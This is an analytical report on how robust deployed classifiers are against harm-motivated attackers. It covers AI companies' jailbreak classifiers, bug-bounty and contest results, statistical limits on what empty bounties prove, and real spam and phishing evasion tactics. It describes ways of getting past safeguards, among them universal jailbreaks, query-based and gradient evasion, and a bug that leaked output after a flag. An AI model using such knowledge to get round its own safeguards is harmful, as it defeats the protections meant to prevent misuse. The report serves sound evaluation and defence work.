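# How well deployed classifiers resist attackers who intend real harm

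## What is a deployed classifier, and what would make it robust?

A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from wanted messages, banks use them to catch fraudulent card payments, and antivirus software uses them to detect malicious files. More recently, companies that offer AI models have added classifiers to stop the models from helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. The classes usually amount to "allow" and "block". A deployed classifier handles a service's real traffic, so most of its inputs are harmless, but a few of the people sending them want the classifier to fail. Its robustness is how well it continues to classify inputs correctly when those people try to defeat it.

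### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers of this sort compute a number, then use it to make a decision. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, tests each message against a list of rules (one looks for a run of exclamation marks in the subject line), adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the default threshold of 5.0 is "quite aggressive" and suits a single user, while an internet provider should choose something like 8.0 or 10.0. The provider needs a higher threshold because its many customers receive different kinds of legitimate mail. A hospital, for example, gets plenty of legitimate messages about drugs.

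A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Raising SpamAssassin's threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Spam filters lean towards letting things through because, as jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* points out, most people find losing a legitimate email much worse than seeing an extra advert. A classifier used as an AI safeguard (any measure meant to stop misuse of a system) also compares a score with a threshold, but a single false negative might be a working step towards a biological weapon. That is a reason to set the threshold lower, but with so much traffic, doing so blocks a very large number of harmless items.

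An invented example shows why. Suppose an AI service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people who want serious help with a weapon. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so every day it blocks 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. The company then raises the threshold until only one harmless conversation in 10,000 is flagged. Wrong blocks fall to 1,000 a day, but some harmful conversations score no higher than odd-looking harmless ones, so detection also falls, say to 60 a day, and the other 40 get through. Which setting is better depends on how bad a miss is, which can't be determined by studying the classifier.

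The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of traffic that is harmful (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on *f*. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this for software that watches a computer system for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to real intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop checking them. When an AI safeguard blocks requests automatically, no officer has to check each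 alarm, but false alarms block legitimate users. If the company also wants staff to investigate flagged accounts, they face the same problem as Axelsson's security officer.

A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what traffic it was measured on. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a classifier for hacking requests at the company Reflection AI and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. At that threshold, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so false positives fall most heavily on people whose legitimate work resembles hacking.

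### How AI companies build the safeguards

Developers already train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training alone has not stopped jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Developers therefore add a separate program, called a classifier. The best-documented line of work is Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. They used a language model to generate examples of both, then trained two classifiers on them. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and estimates from the part so far whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the answer stops there.

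The researchers first limited false positives, for instance to at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on one collection of multi-turn chats. They then chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

An early prototype without such limits refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%, and one built only for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The 0.38-point increase is uncertain because it amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant.

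This design was weak because each classifier scored only one half of the conversation, and a prompt and an answer can look harmless separately but not together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. Serious bypasses per attempt fell by more than half, while compute use rose by 50%.

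They reduced the compute needed by using a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate one. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a flag only triggers a second check, which doesn't affect the user. In their test, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, though newer models and better engineering account for a good part of that reduction.

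The last step was to add a linear probe. While a model produces text, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, for every token and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, much as SpamAssassin adds up the weights of its rules. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, a probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

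| Anthropic system, as Cunningham and colleagues measured it | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that extra computing fell from 23.7% in the first generation to about 1% in the next (if applied to the traffic of its Claude Opus 4.0 model), and that extra refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The computing figures match the table, and the probe clearly reduced the computing needed. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The systems guarded different models at different times, so small gaps probably mean nothing, but most of the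 drop from 0.38% seems to have come before anyone added a probe.

Other companies use similar components. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probes did badly on inputs much longer than their training examples. They designed new probes for the Gemini models and got the best accuracy for the money by pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. The Reflection AI probe keeps a running memory of the conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a general-purpose language model reading the same text, and slowed the service by 0.6% when run on its own graphics processor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists classifiers on text and on activations alongside refusal training and later detection of abuse, with a stricter boundary for accounts the company considers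 higher risk.

A deployed system's robustness also depends on the code around the classifier. During tests of Anthropic's first prototype, the output classifier correctly flagged answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### The safety margin

The classifiers with the very low refusal rates above target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hacking is harder to classify because so much of it is dual use, meaning useful for both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four bands. Ransomware and sabotage of power systems are prohibited; writing exploits and testing a network's defences by attacking it are high-risk dual use; scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use; and debugging and installing patches are benign. For the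 high-risk band, the company says, the difference between a professional and a criminal is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request often doesn't include that information, so a professional and a criminal can send the same request, and no classifier threshold can separate them.

Anthropic's answer is to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these blocked requests a "safety margin", which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Besides catching borderline cases, the margin is a buffer against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier will often unlock only something harmless from the margin. By Anthropic's own grading, every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June was of this minor kind.

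Honest users pay for the buffer. After researchers at Amazon reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and also flagged more routine coding and debugging. A spokesperson made the same admission to Fortune (2026) about another Fable 5 safeguard, for requests to do with AI development: users might see more false positives while the company refined it. A blocked request to Fable 5 goes to a weaker model, which muddies outside measurements too. On one set of agent tasks, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. (The diverted tasks may also have been harder.)

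Anthropic initially set the margin so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology queries. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the number of diverted biology requests had fallen by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Retraining can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms if the classifier gets better at separating harmful from harmless requests, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. After the update, professional work in virology or drug development still went to the weaker model.

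### Robust against whom?

Whether a classifier is robust depends on who is attacking it. Security engineers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states who is attacking, what they want, what they know, what access they have and what they can spend. It should also state what happens to them if they are caught.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. A spammer succeeds if a small fraction of a million messages arrives. Sharma and colleagues considered a non-expert trying to make a weapon, who needs detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. They therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of forbidden requests. That choice is reasonable for a non-expert, but a trained chemist stuck on one step would need much less.

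An attacker's knowledge includes at least two separate skills, hacking and working with language models, and someone can be very good at one and hopeless at the other. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores them separately. One axis measures whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice, and another measures how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. Knowing how the defence works is a further advantage.

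Access covers what the attacker can send and what comes back. In a public contest that Anthropic ran in February 2025, an automatic grader told contestants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and much more dangerous. Budget includes money, time, computing power and spare accounts. The risk of being caught also matters, because someone planning a crime may lose their account or be investigated if they keep triggering the classifier, while a contestant loses only time. The classifier's test scores don't measure how much the fear of being caught changes attackers' behaviour, so that has to be studied separately.

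### Accuracy, fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Average accuracy is the easiest figure to produce, but it is the least useful here because a program that allowed everything in the hypothetical service above would be right 99.999% of the time.

Researchers learn more by collecting known attacks and counting how many succeed. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, Anthropic's first-generation classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Alfano and colleagues replayed an automated attacker's earlier attacks on their model, and the share that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacks covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and for 16 of them at least one successful attack still went unflagged. Those 16 matter far more than the 0.56% to an attacker who can retry without limit. The automated attacker had also received no feedback from the new classifier,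 and the paper describes its result only as interception of recorded attacks.

An adaptive attacker sends an attack, sees it fail, changes it and tries again, and so can end up with attacks that no fixed collection contained. Sharma and colleagues warned that their figures for an improved classifier might not be representative, because nobody had yet aimed attacks at that version. Testing how well a classifier resists adaptive attacks requires people or programs that try to break the actual system. Authorised attempts to do this are called red-teaming, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to make them under set rules.

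Even then, the result depends partly on who was attacking. In the bounty on Anthropic's two-stage cascade, no participant found a jailbreak that answered every target question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Neither group was trying to get a weapon. A harm-motivated attacker, who attacks a classifier in order to do what it exists to prevent, may be less skilled but more patient than those experts, or may have a state's money and a strong wish to avoid notice. When is a result against one adversary evidence about another?

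## What do bug bounties measure?

Most of the public evidence on how AI classifiers hold up against people who keep adapting their attacks comes from bug bounties and contests. The organisers record how often participants get answers to forbidden questions and how many hours they work. The number of hours per success depends heavily on who took part and under what rules, so it does not by itself show how hard the classifier is to break.

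### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic ran its first classifier bounty privately through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for other firms. About 800 people applied. A language model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. It asked them to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype classifiers, answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

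To grade participants' answers, Sharma and colleagues first put each question to a model without safeguards and made a checklist of the key information in its replies. Another model then counted how many checklist items each participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. The reward rose with the number of questions passed, up to $15,000. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after hearing which answers had passed.

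Of the 405 people, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. In about two months, participants filed 113 reports, of which the researchers counted 85. No report passed all ten questions. Nine passed more than six, but when the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all for partial successes.

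Even some of the partial successes were weaker than they looked. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited the checklist, with answers that contained the right keywords but would have been little use to anyone following them. When the researchers tried a tenth of the participants' queries on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% produced an answer that counted, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifier. However, the prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic to be deployable.

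In February 2025 Anthropic put a newer version, aimed at chemical weapons, online for a week and let anyone attack it. The challenge had eight questions. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through for five days. Then four participants did, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one had a universal jailbreak, one had something close to it, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

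Anthropic's headline count for the challenge is 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, but the 339 are only the people who passed at least one question. A total of 13,960 people tried, and they spent more than 10,000 hours. So the challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or one in more than 10,000 hours if you include the people who passed no questions.

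The next programme, in May 2025, was again by invitation. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The announcement doesn't include the results. Those results are probably among the ones Cunningham and colleagues published later, because the oldest of the four systems in their paper also guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

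Participants in these later campaigns faced eight questions and competed for a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the table are the standard 95% ranges for counts this small and do not come from the paper.

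| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries (95% interval) | Finds that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 0 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0 |

The last row is the result Anthropic advertises for its second-generation classifiers, one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The rates fall steadily down the table, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the exchange classifier were no better than the design it replaced, a gap at least this favourable would turn up about one time in four. The three newer systems can be pooled because they all read the answer together with its prompt, and pooling them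 gives better evidence. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 22. The new design probably helped, but nobody can tell from these counts which of the three versions is strongest.

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. The last campaign's 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours average nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. A thousand small variations on one failed idea add as much to the denominator as a thousand different ideas.

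### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has run a series of private bounties on biology. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks by itself. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do this with several prompts. The next round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), kept the same prizes and also required that the prompt not set off moderation. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the list to five questions and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

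None of these announcements reports whether anyone won an earlier round, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't tell the reason for the doubling. OpenAI may have wanted people to try harder because nobody had succeeded, or it may have wanted to know how much was left to find after somebody had.

OpenAI also runs two public bounties in addition to the private one. The safety bounty, launched in March, covers such things as hijacking another user's AI agent but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The other bounty covers ordinary software flaws and pays far more. Since November 2026, a critical flaw can earn a base reward of $30,000 and an exceptional one $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Someone who could find either an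 exceptional software flaw or a universal biology jailbreak would have a clear financial reason to look for the software flaw.

### What an empty bounty rules out

Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, no matter who is working or how long they have been at it. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). The highest rate that an empty bounty leaves reasonably possible is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

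e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *r* = (ln 20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

For 3,000 hours, this gives an upper limit of one find per 1,000 hours. At that rate, participants would find three universal jailbreaks on average, but one time in 20 they would find none. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the bounty can't show that.

One find per 1,000 hours isn't very reassuring. At that rate, five people working full time would expect to succeed in about five weeks. A thousand hobbyists spending ten hours each would expect ten successes, and anyone who succeeded could post the jailbreak for others to use. To bring the bound down to one find per 10,000 hours, a company would need 30,000 hours of testing without a find.

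The number of hours is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided their usage logs into short time slots, counted a participant as working in any slot with at least one query, and chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The figure "over 3,000" reflects the low end of that interval. Across the interval, the bound ranges from one find per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500. The researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the true bound weaker.

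When a programme has one find instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. The second-generation system had one high-risk find in 1,736 hours, so the data are consistent with a rate as high as one per 370 hours. No attack answered all eight questions, so the upper bound for such attacks is one per 580 hours. That is a weaker guarantee than the first bounty gave for the prototype, even though the newer system may well be harder to break, because testers spent fewer hours on it.

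### Hours are not interchangeable

The calculation counts an hour of a beginner's time the same as an hour of an expert's. Suppose that nine of the 183 active participants in the first bounty could each find a universal jailbreak once per 100 hours on average, and that the other 174 could never find one. If everyone worked equally long, the nine would have contributed about 150 of the 3,000 hours, and there would have been a 23% chance that the bounty found no universal jailbreak. The average rate over all participants would be one find per 2,000 hours, which is within the bound, but each of the nine would need, on average, only two and a half weeks of full-time work to find one.

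That example is invented, but the real results support the same conclusion. The one high-risk find against the second-generation system took 30 hours. If every hour in that campaign had been equally likely to produce it, at a rate of one per 1,736 hours, a given participant would have had less than a 2% chance of succeeding in 30 hours. This is weak evidence, because one of the many participants could have been lucky. The results for the two-stage cascade are better evidence, because the experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants missed in 569,000 queries.

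People also learn as they go. In the public challenge, all four complete passes came in the last two days of seven. If they had been equally likely to come at any time, the chance of that would be (2/7)^4, or under 1%. This may be partly because prizes were introduced on the third day, and partly because eight levels take a while to complete. If effort was spread evenly, participants had put in about 2,600 hours by the end of day five without a complete pass, and Anthropic could have concluded that the rate was at most one per 880 hours. In the next 1,100 hours there were four, or about one per 260 hours.

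Participants also quit. The average active participant in the first bounty worked between 16 and 26 hours, depending on which estimate of the total you use. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own account, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. If those times are typical, many participants in the first bounty quit before they were likely to succeed. In that case, 180 people who each try for 16 hours provide much weaker evidence than 30 people who each try for 100, although the formula gives almost the same bound for both.

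The bound can be wrong in either direction, depending on the attacker. It is too pessimistic for someone who is less skilled than the average participant and gives up sooner, and too optimistic for a patient specialist, who is the attacker a company would most want to know about.

### What the rules shape

A bounty can only find weaknesses in what its organiser puts in scope. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on exchanges with its contractors. Nobody needed a jailbreak in those exchanges, and a bounty participant attacking a guarded model would not have noticed the gap. OpenAI leaves a smaller gap by dividing attacks between two programmes. Its public safety bounty accepts ways of evading an account ban, while its private programme accepts biology jailbreaks.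 A real attacker might need both at once, but OpenAI does not ask participants in either programme to combine them.

The companies also screen participants. Anthropic graded applicants partly on their ethics, and OpenAI invites a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". Screening is sensible when the task is to extract weapons information, but it is meant to exclude attackers who intend real harm, whose behaviour the companies most want to predict.

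The questions are fixed in advance and have to be safe to show to hundreds of strangers. Sharma and colleagues chose ones that were not hazardous in themselves, so the list may leave out what a serious attacker would most want to ask. The questions also varied in difficulty: more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question, but only four passed on the hardest. Since a complete success requires every answer, one or two hard questions can decide whether a bounty finds any. A real attacker asks about the steps where they are stuck, which might be the easy ones.

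The organiser's payment rules also affect what participants find and report. The first bounty paid for partial results, but an answer with half the unguarded model's detail earned the money for that question, so participants had no reason to get a better one. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three quarters of the detail. At the same time, it raised the reward for universal attacks and cut it for less universal ones. These changes give participants a reason to aim higher, but also less reason to write up an attack that works on six of the eight questions, which the table above counts as high-risk. Some of the fall in high-risk finds may therefore be a fall in reporting. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 rounds were stricter still, paying the main prize only for the first success and leaving any reward for partial results to the company's discretion.

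Participants can usually fail as often as they like. Anthropic's first programme included being blocked three times in its definition of an active participant, and during the public challenge Anthropic neither updated the classifiers nor investigated people who kept triggering them. Sharma and colleagues also told participants how the system was built. These conditions make the tester's job easier than a criminal's. OpenAI's rule against triggering moderation is more realistic, but as worded it applies only to the winning prompt, and a tester may have triggered moderation many times while developing it.

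Some rules help the tester and others hold them back, and there is no obvious way to add up the effects. Confidentiality makes the overall effect even harder to estimate. Anthropic has published its hours, counts and criteria for success in enough detail for an outsider to recalculate the rates. OpenAI has published the prizes and rules for its biology bounties, but no results.

### Why run them anyway

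A company's own testers know how the system is supposed to work and may not think to use it any other way. In HackerOne's account of the public challenge, Dane Sherrets, who works there, argues that outsiders complement the builders' work because they tend to look for what others missed. HackerOne sells this service, so he has an interest in saying this, but the record supports him. One report in the first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to rely on the programming error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic learned of the error from someone who wanted a reward and did not intend to use the chemistry.

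The attacks remain useful after the programme ends. Cunningham and colleagues chose between designs for their probe using about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, all from testers whose attacks had never been in the training data. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, draws the attacks for the safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from 19 public contests. It counts 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

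A count of hours is useful too, even if the bound it gives is weak. Before these programmes, a company could say that it had tested its safeguards thoroughly without giving details. Now a reader can at least ask how many hours the testing took, who did it and what they found. The counts don't support a ranking of companies, because every programme has its own questions, prizes and definition of success. A ranking requires someone to attack all the models in the same way, as the research group FAR.AI did with four of them in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two withstood the attacks, and the other two were each broken for under $300.

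Bug bounties that accept reports from a wide range of people now take more work to run. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. An AI company that opens its programme to everyone can expect the same flood, while one that relies on invitations has fewer reports to read but hears from a narrower range of people.

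Bounties also test a system from the outside, where one strong safeguard can hide the absence of another. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all their safeguards on refused every request throughout the assessment, so a bounty hunter trying the same requests on the finished product would not have noticed the problem. OpenAI has also given custom configurations to government testers, who have sent it more than a dozen detailed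 vulnerability reports.

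## What do attackers of spam, malware and fraud filters actually do?

Unlike classifiers in a bug bounty, spam and malware filters face attackers nobody invited. They have done so for more than twenty years, so they provide the longest record of how people behave when they want to do what a filter is meant to stop. AI Village, a community of security researchers who work on AI, said in comments to the US standards agency NIST that the first attack on a production AI system was probably in 2003, when spammers added extra words to their messages to get them past a filter made by the security company Sophos. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other ever since.

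Academic researchers have written thousands of papers on a more mathematical kind of attack. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals have little use for it. The paper has co-authors at Meta and at Norton's research group. It grew out of a seminar where people from industry kept saying "Real attackers guess", as Apruzzese and colleagues recall in a later talk.

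### Gradients, copies and guesses

A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how much a classifier's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For a rule-based filter like SpamAssassin, the gradient is more or less the list of rule scores. Anyone who can read that list knows which change to a message would lower its total the most. A neural network has no such list to read, but someone who has its learned weights can calculate one for any input. They then change the input a little in the direction that lowers the score, recalculate, and repeat:

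new input = old input − (step size × gradient of the score)

An input that an attacker changes to evade a filter must still work. A phishing page (a fake login page that imitates a real company's) must still look right to the victim, and malware must still run.

This method needs the model's weights, which companies rarely share. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time and seeing how the score changes. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, so one estimate takes 30,001 queries, while someone with the weights needs a single calculation. Other methods use far fewer queries.

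Attackers can also train a copy of the classifier on its outputs, then calculate gradients on the copy. Inputs that fool the copy often fail against the original. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites experiments in which attackers with realistic, incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge.

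Guessing is much simpler. The attacker changes something, sends it, and keeps whatever works. Attackers can also target the software around the classifier instead, which Schneier, in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, expects to be the usual method. Consistent with this, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, found that many of the incidents in a collection of 32 AI security incidents came from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practice.

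### Facebook's spam filters

Apruzzese and colleagues base their argument on three case studies, and the first describes how Facebook fights spam. Facebook has four layers of defence, whereas research papers on spam usually assume a single classifier that reads a post and immediately lets the sender know whether it passed. The top layer looks for automation, such as scripts that send many requests in a short time. The second checks whether an account got its access legitimately, because fake and stolen accounts commit most of the abuse. The third looks at what the account does, including how fast it acts and whom it contacts. Only the bottom layer examines the content itself, for example to detect nudity or hate speech, and this is where the neural networks that researchers like to attack are most useful.

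A spammer has to get through all four layers, and usually can't tell which one stopped them. The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may be allowed to post less. Facebook may respond by deleting the post, banning the user, asking them to solve a puzzle to prove they are human, or waiting, so the same post can get different reactions on different days. That makes guessing slow, and an attacker who sent thousands of near-identical posts to estimate a gradient would probably never get past the top layer.

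This case study describes a defence and doesn't count attacks. It gives good reasons for spammers to avoid query-heavy methods, but no evidence of what they do instead. Its argument also depends on spammers needing volume. A single spam post earns almost nothing, so they have to send a great many, which makes them easier to detect. One of the paper's reviewers objected that a careful spammer could behave like a normal user. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, but replied that such attacks would be rare because they cost too much for what they earn. Someone who wants one set of weapon instructions from an AI model doesn't need volume, so an AI company can't count on the same protection.

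### Phishing pages that got a doubtful score

For the second case study, the researchers looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. The researchers then asked a security company for the records of its phishing detector, a set of image classifiers that check, for example, whether a page's logo matches a well-known brand. Pages with a doubtful score go to human analysts.

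In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 of those connected with the 40 most imitated websites got a doubtful score. Two authors reviewed these pages until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. They had to review about 4,600 pages, which suggests that the whole set contained roughly 200 such attempts. The other pages they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

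The tricks in the 100 pages were crude. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). The phishers left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how anyone made these pages, since a page altered with gradients can look like one altered by guesswork, and only the attacker knows which method they used. A bigger problem is that a page that fooled the detector completely would have got a confident "harmless" score, so no analyst would have seen it. A gradient attack keeps lowering the score until the page passes, so successful gradient attacks would mostly be missing from this sample. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and give a modern detector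 trouble, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better.

### A contest to evade phishing detectors

The third case study is a public contest from 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the code so that each page looked the same on screen but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. They couldn't inspect the detectors, but they could see each one's score. They had 42 days and could submit as often as they liked, but ties went to the team with the fewest queries. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

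| Final place | Queries | First submission | Finished | Who and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two researchers from the security company Kaspersky |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Probably a script |

The winners were about 31 times as efficient as the fourth team in their use of queries, but the person in third place probably did best on working time. Apruzzese and colleagues calculate that the winners spent eight times as much human time as that person, but this assumes that both worked from the first day to the last, and there is no record of what they did before day 31.

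The scoring rule also changed how people attacked. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. A criminal isn't competing for a rank and would probably choose whatever takes the least work, which might well be the fourth team's script.

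An appendix to the paper describes an earlier contest, from 2020, in which some participants built malware detectors and others attacked them. The winning detector, which had an extra layer meant to catch people probing it, stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, using a simple and well-known way of packaging malicious code.

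### How much access do outsiders have?

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their experiments, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system. More than a quarter never mentioned cost, and only three gave a cost in dollars, according to the team's talk.

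In 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work on AI in industry what an outsider can access in their systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) compares the answers with what researchers assume for six kinds of attack: poisoning (corrupting the training data), backdoors (planting a hidden trigger in a model), evasion (altering an input to get a wrong answer), copying the model, and two ways of extracting private facts about the training data. Each of the six was possible against at least one respondent's system.

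For evasion, the kind of attack that matters most to a filter, the share of systems open to attack depended greatly on how much access the attack required. Only 4.1% of respondents had systems that let outsiders both see the model and send it inputs, as a full gradient attack requires. When Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement to see the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to anything.

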